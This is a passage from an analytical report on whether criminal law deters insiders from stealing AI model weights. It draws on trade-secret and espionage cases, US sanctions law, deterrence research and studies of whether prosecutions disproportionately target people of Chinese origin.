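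Nobody has publicly accused Alfozan of taking weights. OpenAI said in October that no weights, source code or customer data had been taken, but it said this before the allegation about Dropbox. A cloud account could hold a frontier model's weights, while photographs and sound recordings could not.

The authorities did well to arrest him nine days after staff found the recorder, but they had a physical device and camera footage, and he was, by luck, still in the country. If an engineer with the same ticket had sent out a checkpoint the evening before the flight, he would have been abroad well before the ninth day.

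### Hacking tools sold to a Russian broker

The police could reach Peter Williams but not his buyer in Russia. Williams, an Australian living in Washington, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it sells to Russian state and private customers. He used a false name and encrypted messages, and took payment in cryptocurrency. Operation Zero agreed to pay him millions of dollars, and he received about $1.3 million.

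Trenchant's secure network had access controls and required more than a password to log in, but Williams's position gave him full access, including to records of other people's activity. He copied the files to a portable drive at the company's offices in Sydney and Washington, took the drive out, and moved the files to his own devices. When the company discovered a leak in 2024, he oversaw the internal inquiry and kept selling while a colleague came under suspicion. Any system that relies on staff to notice and report a theft is weakest when the thief is senior enough to run the investigation.

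Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and the company put its losses at $35 million. On February 24, 2026, a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, nearly twice what Chenguang Gong received for taking missile-detection blueprints. American courts can therefore punish an insider severely for selling to a foreign buyer, if they can get hold of the insider. Williams had been talking to the FBI for months before it confronted him, and he did not run.

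His case is probably the closest anyone has come to selling stolen weights. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software, and it is the main component of a hacking tool. Like weights, it can be copied without altering the original, and a competent buyer can use it at once without understanding how its makers developed it. In both cases the most dangerous buyer may be a government, and the owner can't get the copies back. The US Treasury said Operation Zero had passed the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

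Weights are harder to steal and sell than exploits, but the damage from their theft is harder to limit. Exploits are tiny files, so the portable drive that Williams used would have held thousands of them, while a large model could fill it. Brokers like Operation Zero publish price lists for exploits, and no comparable market in weights is publicly known. A seller of weights would have to find a customer with enough chips to run them, and would risk meeting an undercover agent with each approach. But the victim of an exploit theft can limit the damage by telling the software's maker, because the exploit stops working on updated devices once the maker fixes the flaw, whereas no update can disable a stolen model on someone else's computers.

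### A buyer that American courts could not punish

Prosecutors can also charge the buyer if it is a company. They tried for more than 14 years to do this with Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steel maker, and three of its subsidiaries.

The case began with people in the United States. Walter Liew, a consultant in California, sold DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide to Pangang companies under contracts worth more than $20 million. Robert Maegerle, a retired DuPont engineer, helped him. A jury convicted both men in 2014. Liew received 15 years in prison and Maegerle two and a half.

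The Pangang companies were indicted in February 2012, but their trial did not open until July 2026. Federal rules at the time of the indictment required prosecutors to deliver a summons to a company's representative in the United States and mail a copy to an address there. The Pangang companies had no suitable office, and a judge ruled that the government had not validly served them through an American affiliate. Prosecutors could not serve foreign companies abroad until the rules changed in December 2016. The Pangang companies then argued that they were arms of the Chinese state and therefore immune from prosecution. The appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in 2025.

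A few days later the Justice Department dropped the charges with prejudice, so it can never bring them again. In the 15 years after the first arrests, the sellers had received long sentences, but no criminal court had penalized the companies that allegedly paid them. Even a conviction might have achieved little, because a company cannot go to prison and an American court would have had trouble collecting a fine from assets in China.

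### A spy who went home early

Catching a foreign official is harder still, but American agents have done it. Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, collected aviation technology by inviting engineers from Western companies to China, supposedly to give university lectures. One of his guests in 2017 was an engineer at GE Aviation, whose jet engines have fan blades made of a composite material that competitors wanted to copy. The FBI approached the engineer, who agreed to cooperate. With the company's help, he sent Xu a harmless document and then a list of the files on his work laptop. Xu proposed meeting in Europe to copy the laptop's contents.

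Belgian police arrested him in April 2018 when he arrived for the meeting, and Belgium extradited him that October. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer brought to the United States for trial. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, among other charges, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years.

Xu served less than seven years, including pretrial custody. In November 2024 the United States released him and two other Chinese prisoners, and China freed three Americans. One of the other two Chinese prisoners was Ji Chaoqun, a former student in Chicago who had worked for Xu's ministry and was serving an eight-year sentence. Ji's release is more relevant to insiders than Xu's because Ji was a recruit living in the United States, not a career officer.

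An insider could hardly count on a prisoner exchange. Exchanges are rare, they depend on which prisoners each side wants back, and a government is unlikely to use one to recover an engineer who sold a file for money. But a recruiter can now point to Ji when promising that the state looks after its people, and even an unreliable promise can make a prison term seem shorter. Exchanges also give governments an incentive to detain foreigners they might be able to trade for their own prisoners.

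Xu's case shows how a company's report can help agents catch a foreign buyer's representative. GE worked with the FBI before the theft was complete, so agents could choose the bait and wait until Xu entered a country that would extradite him. If GE had just dismissed its engineer, Xu would have stayed in China and looked for another engineer to invite.

### Sanctions without a trial

When prosecutors cannot bring the buyer to court, the government can impose sanctions instead. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a sanctions law that President Biden signed in January 2023, directs the president to identify foreign people and companies that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The law covers only thefts that took place after it came into force and that have contributed to, or are reasonably likely to lead to, a significant threat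 to the country's national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

The law also covers those who significantly supported the theft with money, materials or technology. For a company, the president must impose at least five measures from a list that includes freezing its property in the United States, blocking exports to it and barring Americans from investing in it. For an individual, the measures are a property freeze and a ban on entering the country.

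This is a much lower hurdle than a criminal conviction. Officials need not convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, find the target or wait for an extradition. Nor do they have to show that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. A jury found that Ding had meant to, but the judge ruled the evidence insufficient and overturned the espionage verdicts. The law repeatedly uses the word "significant" without setting a threshold, so officials have wide discretion over whom to list. A listed company can ask to be removed or sue in an American court, but only after the sanctions have taken effect, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

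The government did not use the law until three years later, when it sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, on February 24, 2026, the day Williams was sentenced. The sanctions freeze anything they hold in the United States and make it a crime for Americans to do business with them. This is unlikely to do much harm to a Russian broker who sells to Russian customers and pays in cryptocurrency. It may do more to deter sellers, since any American who now deals with Operation Zero risks prosecution for violating sanctions, even if the tools are the seller's own.

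The second known use, in October 2026, concerned AI. The State Department listed Zhisuan, the company Ding had founded in China, and MiraclePlus, the start-up incubator that had backed it. Some of Ding's uploads predated the law, so only those from January 2023 onwards could support the listing. MiraclePlus is the more important target, because Zhisuan was a small company with little to lose. An incubator makes its money by investing in many young companies, some of which will want American investors, customers or computer chips, and a sanctioned shareholder puts all of these at risk. Other investors now have a reason to ask a founder who has just left Google where the technology came from.

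### Would it be better to punish the buyers?

There is a good argument for deterring the organisations that would use stolen weights. Most thefts of weights for profit need a buyer or a new employer with a large supply of chips, and few organisations qualify. These organisations also last longer than a single theft and have more to lose than one engineer. If they refused stolen models, sellers would have nobody to sell to.

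The clearest evidence comes from a case about memory chips. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, without a licence. Days later, prosecutors announced charges that Fujian Jinhua had conspired with UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to steal designs from the American company Micron. Fujian Jinhua depended on American machines, and its plans for mass production collapsed within months. UMC, which had American customers and investors to consider, came to court, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. The export ban and the fine were both far heavier than any penalty the courts imposed on Pangang.

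In February 2024, however, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Fujian Jinhua because the government had not proved its case. By then the company had spent more than five years under restrictions. The speed that makes sanctions a threat to guilty buyers also puts innocent ones at risk, which is a strong reason to demand good evidence before using them.

Good evidence would be especially hard to find for stolen weights. A competitor can buy a chipmaker's products and take them apart, but a laboratory could run a stolen model on its own servers for research, or use it to train another model, and outsiders might never see its output. The threat is also weaker against companies that the United States already denies its best chips, because they have less American trade to lose, and a foreign intelligence service has none. Punishing buyers would therefore work best against commercial laboratories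 that sell abroad or rely on American suppliers, and hardly at all against the states that worry security officials most.

The threat of sanctions would also affect only some insiders. An engineer hoping to sell a model, or to bring one to a new employer, would find fewer companies willing to take it if they feared sanctions, but a person who posts the weights online out of conviction doesn't need a buyer.

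## Does the threat of prison change what insiders do?

The law can deter an insider from copying a model's weights only by changing what they expect to happen if they do. Economists and criminologists have studied how drivers, teenagers and repeat offenders make such decisions, and other researchers have studied employees who misuse company computers. None of this work covers people who steal AI models, so any conclusion about weight theft is an inference from other kinds of misconduct.

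### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, analysed crime as a choice like any other. On his account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. A person offends if the expected utility of the crime exceeds the utility they could get by using their time in some other way. He defined the expected utility as

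EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the crime, f the punishment converted into money, p the probability of conviction and U the value that the person places on each outcome. Someone who is indifferent to risk looks only at the average. That person steals if the gain, beyond what honest work would bring, is larger than p × f.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer who copies a checkpoint faces a 50 percent chance of detection. Prosecutors charge 30 percent of the people detected and convict 85 percent of those charged, and everyone convicted serves 24 months. The expected penalty is

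0.5 × 0.3 × 0.85 × 24 ≈ 3.1 months

Doubling the prison term would raise the expected penalty from about three months to about 6.1, while raising the chance of detection to 90 percent would raise it to about 5.5. An engineer who would pay $50,000 to avoid each month in prison (also an invented figure) would put the current three-month penalty at about $150,000, which is small compared with what a valuable file might sell for. Peter Williams received about $1.3 million for his employer's hacking tools.

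This arithmetic assumes that offenders respond equally to a percentage change in the probability of punishment and in its severity, but most of the evidence is against that. If they did, longer sentences would look cheaper than better detection, because a legislature can double a maximum with one vote while better detection costs money every year. Becker showed that if offenders were also indifferent to risk, society would lose least by catching almost none of them and punishing those it caught extremely harshly. He thought the cost of catching people might explain why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

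### Why certainty deters more than severity

Daniel Nagin's research review *Deterrence* concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research institute, makes the same point.

The best studies compare similar people who faced different penalties. In Florida, punishments for most crimes become much heavier when an offender turns 18, yet Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Raphael and Ludwig found no effect from a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent gun cases to federal courts, where sentences were far longer. California's three-strikes law did deter some people. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for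 a third, than among comparable people with one. But the researchers calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.

Short but near-certain punishments have done better. In an experiment with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a brief jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. Policing studies also suggest that certainty matters. When police in one experiment doubled their patrols at crime hot spots, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent.

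One explanation is that offenders bear much of the cost as soon as somebody catches them. They can lose their job, their standing and the respect of their family whatever sentence a judge later imposes. Suppose that the engineer in the example would lose their career if the company detected the theft, and regards that as being as bad as 60 months in prison. The expected cost is then

0.5 × 60 + 3.1 ≈ 33 months

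When the total includes the lost career as well as prison, doubling the prison term raises it to only about 36 months, while raising detection to 90 percent raises it to almost 60. Better detection therefore adds more than eight times as much as the longer prison term, whereas the two changes had similar effects when the total included only prison.

Longer sentences also have diminishing returns. An engineer loses a job and a reputation in the first months of prison, while the tenth year takes away only another year of freedom. If each further year hurts less than the one before, a likely short sentence will deter even a cautious person more than an unlikely long one, when the average time served is the same. Becker instead concluded from the greater effect of certainty that offenders must like risk, because the unlikely long sentence is the bigger gamble and only someone who enjoys gambling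 would prefer it.

Offenders act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review by a Yale psychologist, finds that the perceived certainty of punishment often affects behaviour, but usually weakly. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. The review also cites an estimate that a risk has little or no effect until it reaches about 30 percent. If that is roughly right, the one-in-58 chance of prison in the earlier invented example would deter hardly anyone, and the one-in-three chance for a closely watched frontier model would be barely high enough to have an effect.

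Law enforcement relies heavily on people overestimating their chance of being caught. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunken driving that reduced offences until drivers realised the true risk was still low. AI engineers are probably harder to fool for long, because they know roughly what their company logs and some may have built the logging system.

Most of this evidence comes from street crime. Corporate crime is a closer comparison, and there too detection seems to matter. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay on Schell-Busey and colleagues' meta-analysis of corporate deterrence, singles out more frequent inspections as particularly important.

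Harsher penalties still have some effect, although not always the intended one. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. Higher fines alone reduced repeat offending only slightly. When the fines came with extra penalty points, which can eventually lead to the loss of a licence, repeat offending fell by 4.6 percentage points. But the extra points also led more drivers to name somebody else as the driver. Insiders can also respond to the threat of punishment with evasion. Linwei Ding passed Google's documents through a notes application and lied to the company's investigator, so fear of detection seems to have led him to hide the theft rather than abandon it.

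Severe penalties may also do little unless somebody is watching. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) is a mathematical model of an organisation that decides how closely to monitor people. The probability of monitoring needed to deter someone is

benefit of the offence ÷ penalty if detected

A heavier penalty lowers that threshold, but in the model it deters people only if the organisation is committed to gathering information. A company that monitored less because Congress had raised the maximum sentence could cancel out the benefit.

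### Studies of employees who break the rules

The research closest to insider theft is on employees' misuse of their employers' computers. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 empirical studies from 2000 to 2022. Forty-nine rely entirely on employees' self-reports, often about how they would behave in an imagined situation. Many concern minor misconduct, such as shopping online at work.

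Many of the studies found that employees who expected the company to detect violations were more inclined to follow its rules. Findings on severity are less consistent. Some studies found that harsher penalties helped, others found no effect, and two by Herath and Rao found that employees who expected harsher punishment were less inclined to comply. A meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues estimated effect sizes between 0.3 and 0.5 for both the certainty and severity of punishment. Other pooled estimates are closer to 0.3 and don't clearly show that certainty matters more than severity. They also suggest that severity matters more for malicious misuse than for careless behaviour. A correlation of 0.3 means that expected punishment accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in compliance.

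The similar results for certainty and severity are a reason not to dismiss heavier penalties, but surveys are weak evidence on either. Employees who are inclined to follow rules may also assume that the company enforces them, which would produce a correlation between belief in enforcement and compliance even if nobody was deterred. Someone planning a theft also has a strong reason to lie to a researcher.

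D'Arcy and Hovav found that monitoring had less influence on employees who were skilled with computers, which describes nearly everyone with access to weights. Siponen and Vance found that sanctions no longer had a significant effect once they accounted for the excuses employees use to justify breaking rules. An engineer who helped train a model, for example, may feel entitled to a copy. Ding's lawyers described the documents he took as personal notes.

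*Going beyond deterrence* (2022), a study of deliberate computer abuse by insiders, found that people were more likely to commit abuse if they wanted financial gain or felt that their employer had broken its side of the bargain. The employer's own deterrents had no direct effect on abuse. They weakened the influence of financial motives but not that of grievance. Self-control had a much larger effect than deterrence, with an effect size of 0.195 against 0.048. The law might deter insiders more than employers can, because prison is a heavier threat, but there is little reason to expect it to work better against grievance than against financial motives.

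Few studies observe what employees do. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) followed employees after an organisation began monitoring their internet use. Cyberloafing, or private browsing at work, fell at first, partly because employees worried about punishment. Four months later that effect had gone, but employees were still less willing to help the organisation in ways their job did not require. In another field study, Hensel and Kacprzak found that punishing rule-breakers also changed the behaviour of colleagues who had not been punished. The effect lasted for the three months their data covered, though they had no control group. For an AI company, both results suggest that employees notice enforcement, but one announcement may not influence them for long.

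None of the 53 studies measures trade-secret theft or the effect of a prosecution. We found no study that tests whether a trade-secret law reduced theft, though one may exist. Such a study would be difficult to do well because the Economic Espionage Act took effect throughout the United States at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. Researchers could also count only the thefts that companies noticed and disclosed, and a stronger law might reduce thefts while encouraging more companies to report them.

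### When and why insiders steal

Collections of real cases don't rely on stated intentions, but they include only discovered thefts. The best-known collection belongs to CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. By 2011 it held more than 600 insider cases, including 86 thefts of intellectual property. Many of the thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving their jobs (Software Engineering Institute, 2011).

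An employer's usual threats, dismissal and a blocked promotion, mean little to an engineer who has already resigned. The threat of prosecution or a civil suit still matters, because either can happen after the engineer changes jobs. The law is therefore most useful when the company has the least power to discipline the employee itself. Chenguang Gong, for example, was still copying files after he had accepted a job with a competitor.

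Most of the thieves in CERT's cases apparently wanted to use the material in their own work. Cyderes, a security company that summarises CERT's findings, reports that about a third were starting a business and another 40 percent were joining a competitor. Most of the other cases involved foreign governments or organisations, and very few insiders stole the material to sell it. These proportions come second-hand from old cases, so they are only a rough guide to who would take weights. A large model needs many chips, so thefts for a well-funded buyer or employer are probably a larger share of the danger.

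Insiders also tend to take the information they already use. According to a chapter from CERT's guide, published by InformIT, this makes illicit access hard to distinguish from ordinary work. An engineer who opens a checkpoint every day may reasonably expect that opening it once more will go unnoticed. So the engineer's estimate of the chance of detection, which seems to be the factor that matters most, could be low even in a company that records everything.

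### Which insiders could the law deter?

Employees who are moving to a rival or founding a company are probably the easiest insiders to deter. They plan to keep working openly in the same industry, where their former employer can find them and a conviction would ruin the career the theft was meant to advance. Becker noted that people who could earn more outside prison lose more from a given sentence, and Tyler concludes that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes. Deterrence is weakest when employees can justify the theft to themselves. Someone who takes design notes can believe they are keeping a record of their own work, but that is much harder to believe about a terabyte of weights. The law should therefore be better at deterring these employees from taking weights than from taking documents.

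Sellers also weigh the expected penalty against the gain, but a rich buyer can raise the gain. If a seller expects a penalty equivalent to losing $150,000, an offer of several million dollars will outweigh it, even if the sentence is doubled. A seller may also have good reason to think the risk is low, as Williams did while he oversaw the inquiry into his own leak. The law deters sellers best when they cannot control the evidence against them and any buyer they approach might be an undercover agent.

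Whether the threat of prison deters an insider recruited by a foreign state depends on where they expect to live. A recruit who plans to stay in California has as much to lose as any other engineer, but raising the sentence from ten years to twenty makes no difference to one who expects to be abroad before anyone notices the theft. Recruits may also act partly out of loyalty, so personal gain doesn't fully explain their choice.

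If a foreign security service threatens an insider's parents, the insider will compare that danger with an uncertain future prison term, and few people would choose to protect the model weights. Once the insider has handed over a first, minor document, the threat of prison can even help the blackmailer, because it discourages the insider from confessing and gives the blackmailer a second way to pressure them. A credible promise of protection for people who come forward early would probably prevent more of these thefts than a heavier penalty.

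Disclosers who act from conviction are likely to be the hardest to deter by punishment alone. Tyler finds that deterrence does not work well for crimes that express a feeling, and that calculations of personal gain and loss are seldom the main reason people join terrorist groups. Someone who posts a model online is very different from a terrorist, but may also care more about a cause than about the penalty. However, not every discloser is willing to face punishment. The person who posted Mistral's model used a pseudonym, and a high chance of being identified may deter someone who wants to stay anonymous. Tyler also argues that people obey rules more readily when they think the authority behind them is fair. An AI company that takes its employees' objections seriously might therefore prevent some disclosures that the threat of prison would not.

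### The best case for the law

Most people with access to weights are very unlikely to steal them, and the law may be part of the reason. They have well-paid jobs, often with company shares they will lose if they are dismissed, and their next employer will want to know why they left. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to good opportunities for legitimate work, and few people have better ones than engineers at leading AI companies. Criminal law adds to what they stand to lose. Without it, a thief caught by the company could hope to leave quietly, settle a lawsuit and keep part of the profit. An arrest is public and can end a career even if the sentence is short.

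Punishment can deter crime even if longer sentences add little. Nagin illustrates this with two curves that relate crime to sentence length. Both show much less crime at the present sentence than with no punishment, but on one of them, lengthening the sentence further reduces crime by almost nothing. He thinks the evidence fits that curve better. Durlauf and Nagin also doubt the value of more severe punishment, but accept that deterrence works in many settings.

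A country almost never abolishes punishment, so researchers have few chances to measure its total effect. Denmark came close in September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested its police force. Robbery and other street crime rose sharply. Fraud was less affected, perhaps because police patrols had never done much to prevent it. Theft by employees is more like fraud than robbery in this respect, so the Danish case is better evidence that punishment deters crime in general than that it deters insiders.

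An engineer who considers copying a checkpoint but decides against it for fear of prison does not appear in the data. Court records and CERT's collection cover only people who went ahead. Nagin similarly points out that arrests per reported crime do not measure the risk in opportunities that people passed up because they seemed too dangerous. There may be many deterred engineers or hardly any, because we cannot tell them apart from those who were never tempted. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the law only by the cases in which it failed.

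### When one theft is enough

For most crimes, reducing the number of offences is a success in itself. A shop that prevents nine out of ten thefts has solved most of its problem. Since nobody can recall stolen weights, the first successful theft can do most of the damage, and what matters is the chance that anyone at all succeeds. If N people could take the file, and each has the same independent probability q of doing so in a given year, that chance is

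P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people have access to the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing them in a year. The company then has an 18 percent chance of losing them within a year and a 63 percent chance within five years. Even if the law deterred nine-tenths of these thefts, far more than most of the deterrence research gives reason to expect, the company would still have a 2 percent chance of an irreversible loss within a year and just under a 10 percent chance within five.

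The real situation is probably worse than this calculation suggests, because deterrence works best on the engineer who wants to stay in California and build a career. It is less likely to stop a recruit with a ticket home, an employee whose family is under threat, or a discloser who has decided that the cause is worth a prison term. Some of these people would give the weights to a foreign state or publish them online, and a longer sentence would give them little reason to stop.

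## Have prosecutions singled out people of Chinese origin?

Linwei Ding, Hanjuan Jin, Xiaoqing Zheng and Chenguang Gong, four of the best-documented defendants in American trade-secret cases, were all born in China. This could be because people with ties to China steal more secrets, or because investigators look harder at them. The difference matters because the threat of prosecution deters people only if obeying the law makes them less likely to be prosecuted. If prosecutors charge innocent people because of their ancestry, obeying the law protects people of that ancestry less, and thieves of other backgrounds get less attention than they should.

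Critics say that prosecutors charge too many people of Chinese origin, that they charge them on weaker evidence, and that courts punish them more harshly. Any one of these accusations could be true without the others.

### Three studies of much the same records

*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) covers 136 cases against 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act, filed between 1997 and 2015. Kim found them by searching PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, and left out cases known only from press releases because prosecutors choose which cases to publicise. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), the Committee of 100 study, extended the work to 276 people in 190 cases up to 2020. *Red Scare?*, by the economists Fang and Li (2021), examined 253 cases against 384 people and 35 companies up to June 2021. Fang and Li added 43 cases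 from press releases and got similar results without them. All three studies draw on largely the same court records, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if their samples were independent.

Court records seldom give a defendant's ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it from names. Kim sorted names into Western (including Latin American and Eastern European), Chinese, other Asian and Arabic. If a name was ambiguous, he looked for the person in press releases, then news reports, then Facebook, and a second researcher checked the results. Names changed by marriage or adoption still cause mistakes. For example, only a press release revealed that the defendant Janice Kuang Capener was of Chinese descent. Such errors probably make the count of Chinese defendants slightly too low.

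The 2021 study's figures for Chinese Americans are less reliable than its figures for everyone with a Chinese name, because Kim probably counted some Chinese nationals as Americans. He treated defendants as American unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign, and so classified 51 percent of those of Chinese descent as US citizens. Fang and Li, who also read FBI complaints and sentencing papers, put the share at 36 percent. Their sample was different, which may explain part of the gap.

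In the table below, the comparison group is people with Western names in Kim's studies and all other defendants in Fang and Li's.

| | Kim's 2018 study | Kim's 2021 study | Fang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of defendants before 2009 | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Chinese share from 2009 | 52% | More than half | About half |
| Chinese defendants "possibly innocent" (Kim) or not convicted (Fang and Li) | 21% | 25% | 30% |
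| Same, comparison group | 11% | 11% | 18% |
| Convicted Chinese defendants who got only probation | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| Same, comparison group | 48% | 49% | 46% |
| Average prison term, Chinese defendants | 25 months | 27 months | 37 months |
| Same, comparison group | 11 months | 12 months | 25 months |

Fang and Li's prison terms are longer because their averages cover only people who went to prison.

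### Do prosecutors charge too many people of Chinese origin?

Nobody disputes that the Chinese share of defendants roughly tripled around 2009. That share should be compared with the Chinese share of people who have access to valuable secrets and an opportunity to profit from them, but nobody has counted those people. It is far above the 1.5 percent of the US population that is Chinese American, but that is the wrong comparison because most of the population has no access to trade secrets.

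The increase seems to come mainly from a focus on thefts that benefit China. Of the 159 defendants with Chinese names in Fang and Li's data, 137 were in cases where the alleged beneficiary was in China. Where the beneficiary was American, only 19 of 186 defendants, or about 10 percent, had Chinese names. If prosecutors were simply hostile to Chinese suspects, we would expect that share to be higher.

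The Department of Justice (2020) reported that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. Guo (2021), in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report*, wrote that Kim's finding of 46 percent directly contradicted the department. But it does not contradict the 80 percent figure, which covers only economic espionage, the heavier offence. Kim's figure covers everyone charged under the Act, most of whom faced only the lighter charge of trade-secret theft.

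The Chinese share of defendants doesn't show whether the focus on people of Chinese origin is justified, because it depends on both who steals and whom investigators look at. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes decades of Chinese state efforts to recruit scientists abroad, including the Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008, just before the Chinese share of defendants rose. A government that recruits mainly among its own citizens and emigrants will produce more thieves among them. But if investigators look mainly at one group, they will also find most of their thieves there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people steal secrets for China and 100 steal for rival American companies. If the FBI catches half of the first group and a tenth of the second, 83 percent of the defendants will have stolen for China, although the groups were the same size.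 Kim compares this to police who search mostly Black drivers for drugs and then cite the arrests as a reason to keep doing so.

The court records can't show which explanation accounts for more of the increase. The law professor Lewis (2021) points out in *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’* that the percentages among defendants may not hold among thieves who were never prosecuted or even noticed. Kim himself accepts that Chinese espionage may really have grown. The high share of Chinese defendants is therefore weak evidence of bias.

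### Do they charge them on weaker evidence?

Case outcomes are better evidence because they don't depend on knowing how many people steal. Kim called defendants "possibly innocent" if a jury acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if they pleaded guilty only to making false statements. In his first study, 21 percent of Chinese defendants met this definition, against 11 percent of those with Western names. In the 2021 study, which also counted similar offences that arise from an investigation itself, the figure was 26 percent for all defendants with Asian names and about one in three for Asian Americans.

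"Possibly innocent" is a fair label for these defendants, but the 2021 study's summary uses a stronger one, "falsely accused". Prosecutors can also drop charges because a defendant has agreed to testify against others or a judge has excluded evidence. The 21 percent in the first study was only ten people, two who were acquitted and eight whose charges were dropped. If five of the ten had been convicted, the gap would have disappeared.

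Fang and Li had more cases and a more formal argument, which they took from Gary Becker's work on discrimination. Suppose that a conviction is worth 1 to a prosecutor, that bringing a case costs t, and that the suspect is guilty with probability p. Assuming that courts convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, the prosecutor's expected benefit is

p − t

so a case is worth bringing only if p is at least t. A prejudiced prosecutor behaves as if t were lower for Chinese suspects. That prosecutor will bring weaker cases against them and lose more of those cases. Prejudice should therefore show up as a lower conviction rate, even if Chinese suspects really do steal more often.

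The data fit this prediction. Among defendants whose cases had finished, 30 of 99 with Chinese names were not convicted, compared with 39 of 215 others. Defendants with Chinese names also faced an average of 4.4 counts of trade secret theft, compared with 2.6 for others, but defendants in both groups were convicted on an average of about one.

However, average conviction rates can be misleading. Suppose prosecutors charge everyone who has at least a 60 percent chance of being convicted, whatever their ethnicity. If most Western suspects left clear evidence and had a 95 percent chance, while most Chinese suspects had a 70 percent chance, conviction rates would differ even though the standard was the same. To detect a double standard, researchers would need to compare the weakest cases that prosecutors were willing to bring in each group.

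Fang and Li offer two answers. In their mathematical model the problem disappears, because potential thieves respond to the risk of prosecution until every group is equally likely to be guilty. That assumes thieves know the risk and react to it closely, which research on deterrence gives little reason to believe. Fang and Li also repeated the test on borderline cases, such as those in which one defendant was convicted and another was not, or the sentence was only probation. The gap was still about 12 percentage points, though less statistically certain. But they chose these cases partly by outcome, which the test also measures, so the check isn't independent.

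There are also innocent explanations for the lower conviction rate. Economic espionage is harder to prove than theft. A judge acquitted Jin of espionage in 2012, and another overturned the jury's espionage verdicts against Ding in August 2026, but the theft convictions stood in both cases. When the beneficiary is foreign, some witnesses and documents may also be abroad. Prosecutors may also file charges before the evidence is complete if they fear that a suspect will leave the country. Kim thinks this accounts for some of the collapsed cases but says that prosecutors should assess the risk of flight person by person. Someone who owns a house in Pennsylvania and has children at school there is unlikely to flee, wherever they were born.

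Fang and Li also compared the share prices of 117 victim companies with those of similar firms around the day when prosecutors filed charges. Over a 20-day window, the victims' shares fell by about 2 percent in cases with Chinese defendants and 4 percent in the rest. Fang and Li infer that investors expected the cases against Chinese defendants to fail more often. But investors may instead have thought that the stolen secrets were less valuable, or that a distant Chinese competitor would do less damage than an American one, so the share prices add little to the evidence from the courts.

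The outcomes give moderate support to the claim that prosecutors brought weaker cases against people of Chinese origin, but they don't show why. Prejudice is one possibility. Kim suggests a milder form, in which an honest prosecutor finds ambiguous evidence more convincing because the suspect fits the expected picture of a spy. Fang and Li suggest that the department may have knowingly taken weaker cases to deter future thefts for China. Such a policy would harm innocent people even if it weren't motivated by prejudice.

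### Do courts punish them more harshly?

In all three studies, Chinese defendants were far more likely to go to prison and served longer terms. This is the weakest evidence of bias, even though it looks like the clearest disparity, because none of the researchers could fully account for what each person stole. Under the federal guidelines, the recommended sentence increases with the size of the loss and increases again if the secret goes abroad, so an engineer who takes a file to Shanghai should get a longer sentence than one who takes the same file across town.

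Fang and Li left out everyone charged with economic espionage and found that the difference remained. This makes the comparison fairer, but the sentencing increase for sending a secret abroad also applies to the lighter offence. A few extreme cases also affect the averages. Prison terms for Chinese defendants averaged 37 months with a standard deviation of 41 months, so some were very long.

The authorities also treated the groups differently before trial. According to Kim, 62 percent of defendants with Western names received a summons to appear in court, compared with 22 percent of Chinese defendants, most of whom were arrested. Judges refused bail to 8 percent of Chinese defendants and fewer than 2 percent of those with Western names. Judges usually refuse bail because they fear the defendant will flee, but only one of the 249 people released on bail did. He was a Chinese citizen, but 25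 other Chinese citizens on bail stayed. This does not prove that the detained defendants would have stayed, because judges had released the people they considered safest and had often taken their passports.

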